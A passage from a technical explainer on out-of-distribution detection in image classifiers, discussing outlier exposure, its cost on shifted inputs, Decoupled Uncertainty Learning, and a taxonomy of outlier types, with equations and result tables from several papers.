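The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. Adding noise to familiar images did not work, because the network learned to recognize the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Artificial outliers from an image generator raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by less than two points, while real photographs raised it by nine. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as a larger sample. The outliers didn't need to resemble the test inputs. A house-number classifier trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers could detect emojis.

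Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what this loss does to the softmax output. At an input $x$, familiar data contribute to the loss in proportion to their density $p(x)$, and outliers in proportion to $\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The best output is the weighted average of the two targets:

$$q(y \mid x) = r(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

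Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the input is familiar rather than an outlier, if outliers are $\lambda$ times as common as familiar inputs. The reweighting proof showed that the true class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ contain no information about density, but the new output $q(y \mid x)$ depends on density through $r(x)$. The softmax formula is unchanged, but the network now learns a different target.

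To see the effect in the two-Gaussian example, suppose the outliers are spread evenly over the square from −20 to 20 in both coordinates, and $\lambda = 1$.

| Point | Position | MSP, ideal classifier | MSP, ideal classifier with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Center of the right class | 99.97% | 99.6% |
| (2, 3) | Three units above that center | 99.97% | 79% |
| (2, 10) | Far above it | 99.97% | 50% |
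| (10, 0) | Far to the right of it | Almost 100% | 50% |
| (0, 0) | Midway between the classes | 50% | 50% |

A low MSP now identifies the points far from the data, to which the ordinary classifier assigned near-total confidence. But the ambiguous familiar point at (0, 0) still scores 50%, the same as an outlier, so outlier exposure fixes only one of the two errors that come from using softmax scores to detect outliers.

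A separate detector that estimates $r(x)$ directly would treat (0, 0) as familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested such detectors and found that including the class probabilities often improved detection anyway. In one experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network with an eleventh class for outliers, then scored the same network in two ways. The table gives FPR@95 for both, and for an ordinary network and outlier exposure.

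| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| MSP, outlier exposure | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
| Probability of the outlier class | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Highest probability among the ten known classes | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |

The probability of the outlier class was the best score for detecting house numbers, but using it meant accepting 72% of CIFAR-100 images as familiar, compared with 55% using the highest probability among the known classes. This second score is low if the image resembles the outliers or if the network divides its probability among several known classes. CIFAR-100 images look much like CIFAR-10 images, so the network often gives them a low outlier probability, but it may still divide the rest among several known classes. This is direct evidence that label ambiguity can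 help detect unfamiliar inputs, at least on datasets with few ambiguous familiar images.

In the same results, the benefit of outlier exposure was uneven. It lowered the error by 38 percentage points on house numbers but by only six on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it increased the share of accepted OOD images from 81% to 85%.

Training on outliers also tends to make a detector overfit the covariate shift between the two datasets, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). For instance, if the outliers are sharper than the familiar photographs, the network may learn to detect sharpness instead of new classes. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed a similar problem with text, and detection improved considerably once they processed the outliers to look more like the training data.

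### The cost on shifted but valid inputs

A noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and most users would want the classifier to label it as one. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure makes a correct label less likely. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with images from other ImageNet classes as outliers, and tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of similar objects from other sources. Accuracy was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers.

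They report that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, which other researchers have not found. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to keep the effect on accuracy negligible, and Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.1 points.

The formula for the ideal output helps explain why the damage occurs mostly on shifted inputs. Mixing in a uniform distribution lowers confidence but doesn't change which class comes first, as long as $r(x)$ is above zero. An ideal classifier would therefore lose no accuracy wherever familiar data occur. But if the outliers cover a region where the training data have zero density, the best output there is exactly uniform, so training doesn't push the network to rank the right class first. A heavily corrupted photograph of a dog may fall in such a region.

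Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this conflict the sensitive-robust dilemma and derive a lower bound on the loss for shifted inputs:

$$\text{loss on shifted inputs} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2\,(L_{\text{out}} - \log K)} - 2d$$

$L_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier term of the loss, measured on inputs from new classes. It reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when every prediction is uniform. As a detector approaches that minimum, the square root shrinks and the bound rises. The quantity $d$ measures how differently the available networks can behave on shifted inputs and on inputs from new classes. If $d$ is large, the bound is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ is limited because new classes are so diverse that some of their images will resemble shifted images of familiar classes. This is plausible, but it means the bound helps explain the conflict more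 than it predicts its size.

Their remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), uses distributional uncertainty, the third kind of uncertainty that Malinin and Gales proposed. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities. With parameters (90, 10), the average prediction is 90% cat and 10% dog, and the probability of cat has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With (9, 1), the average is the same but the standard deviation is 9 points. A network can therefore mark an input as unfamiliar by spreading out the distribution, without lowering the average probability of cat.

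DUL fine-tunes an existing classifier to do this on outliers and penalizes changes to the average prediction. The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using low-resolution ImageNet images as outliers. The noisy test images are CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
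| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Energy with outliers | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Prior network (Malinin and Gales) | 95.7% | 85.5% | 4.3% |
| DUL | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on noisy images by 15 points, whereas DUL kept it at the level of ordinary training and detected OOD images about as well. (The average AUROC of outlier exposure here was 98.7%, far above the figures that Wang and Aitchison obtained for it with similar outliers.)

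Zhang and colleagues also added their penalty on changed predictions to ordinary outlier exposure. Accuracy on noisy images recovered to 87.4%, but FPR@95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit of outlier exposure had evidently come from giving unfamiliar images high entropy, which also harms predictions on shifted images. DUL avoids this conflict by using a different output to detect unfamiliar images.

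The loss of accuracy varies. With a different set of outliers, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images by 7 points, not 15. On 200 ImageNet classes, with the other 800 as outliers, it reduced accuracy by 0.1 points but improved FPR@95 by only 5 points. The loss also depends on the weight $\lambda$. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.0005 lowered FPR@95 from 35% to 8% and raised the error rate on noisy images by 4 points. Increasing the weight a thousandfold lowered FPR@95 by less than 3 more points but raised the error rate by another 5 points.

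Not everyone would consider all of this a drawback. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artifacts that make the task impossible, and that a model should reject inputs with such artifacts. If a photograph is so noisy that nobody could reliably identify the dog, a uniform prediction is correct. The accuracy figures in the table do not distinguish such images from those a good classifier should recognize.

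### Different kinds of unfamiliar input

If some unfamiliar inputs lie near a decision boundary and others lie far from all the data, we shouldn't expect a single score to detect both. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) built a taxonomy on this idea in *Are All Outliers Alike?*. They attribute inputs near a boundary to aleatoric uncertainty and inputs far from the training data to epistemic uncertainty. The second group includes inputs between the class clusters, which are far from each class but close to the average of the whole training set. They also distinguish large deviations in directions where a class varies a lot from small deviations in directions where it hardly varies.

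To show that the distinctions matter, they placed three clusters of OOD points around two crescents of familiar data. Cluster A was far from everything, cluster B was far from each class but not from the data as a whole, and cluster C was near the boundary. The table shows the share of OOD points that each score detected with its threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar points.

| Score | OOD points caught | Clusters missed |
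|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from the whole training set | 39% | B and C |
| Maximum softmax probability | 61% | A |
| Distance from each class's main directions of variation | 81% | C |
| Disagreement among the labels of the nearest training points | 15% | A and B |
| Weighted sum of all four | 99.5% | |

The way the scores are combined also matters. Mahalanobis distance and softmax caught different points, and their shares add up to 100%, so flagging every point that either score flagged would apparently have caught nearly all the unfamiliar ones. It would also have raised more false alarms, on up to 10% of the familiar points instead of 5%. But the same group's follow-up paper, *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (2021), reports that a weighted sum of the two scores caught only 63%. In a sum, a low value of one score can offset a high value of the other.

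The follow-up tested a combination of two boundary scores and two distance scores on images. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the combination detected 83% of house numbers, compared with 32% for softmax and 53% for Mahalanobis distance. A harder set contained sea, road, bee and butterfly images, which resemble the ships, cars and birds in CIFAR-10. The combination detected 51% of these, compared with 38% for both softmax and Mahalanobis distance. With a different network, however, it detected 32% of the harder set, slightly fewer than softmax alone.

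For these results, the researchers set the weights with a logistic regression trained on a small sample of familiar and OOD images, an advantage that a deployed detector would lack. Detectors fitted this way can learn to recognize a particular dataset. The researchers report similar results when they replaced the OOD images with adversarial versions of familiar ones, which lessens the concern.

The taxonomy describes where a network places an input, which is not always why the input is hard to classify. Kaur and colleagues give the example of an OOD image whose features lie between those of cats and frogs, and attribute it to aleatoric uncertainty. But a person looking at a picture of a bee or a road would not hesitate between a cat and a frog. The image lies near the boundary between those classes because of how the network extrapolates. A different network might place it far from every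 class, and its uncertainty would then count as epistemic.

Combining both signals still fails when an unfamiliar input lands inside the cluster of a known class, as images of dogs did in Li and colleagues' classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks.
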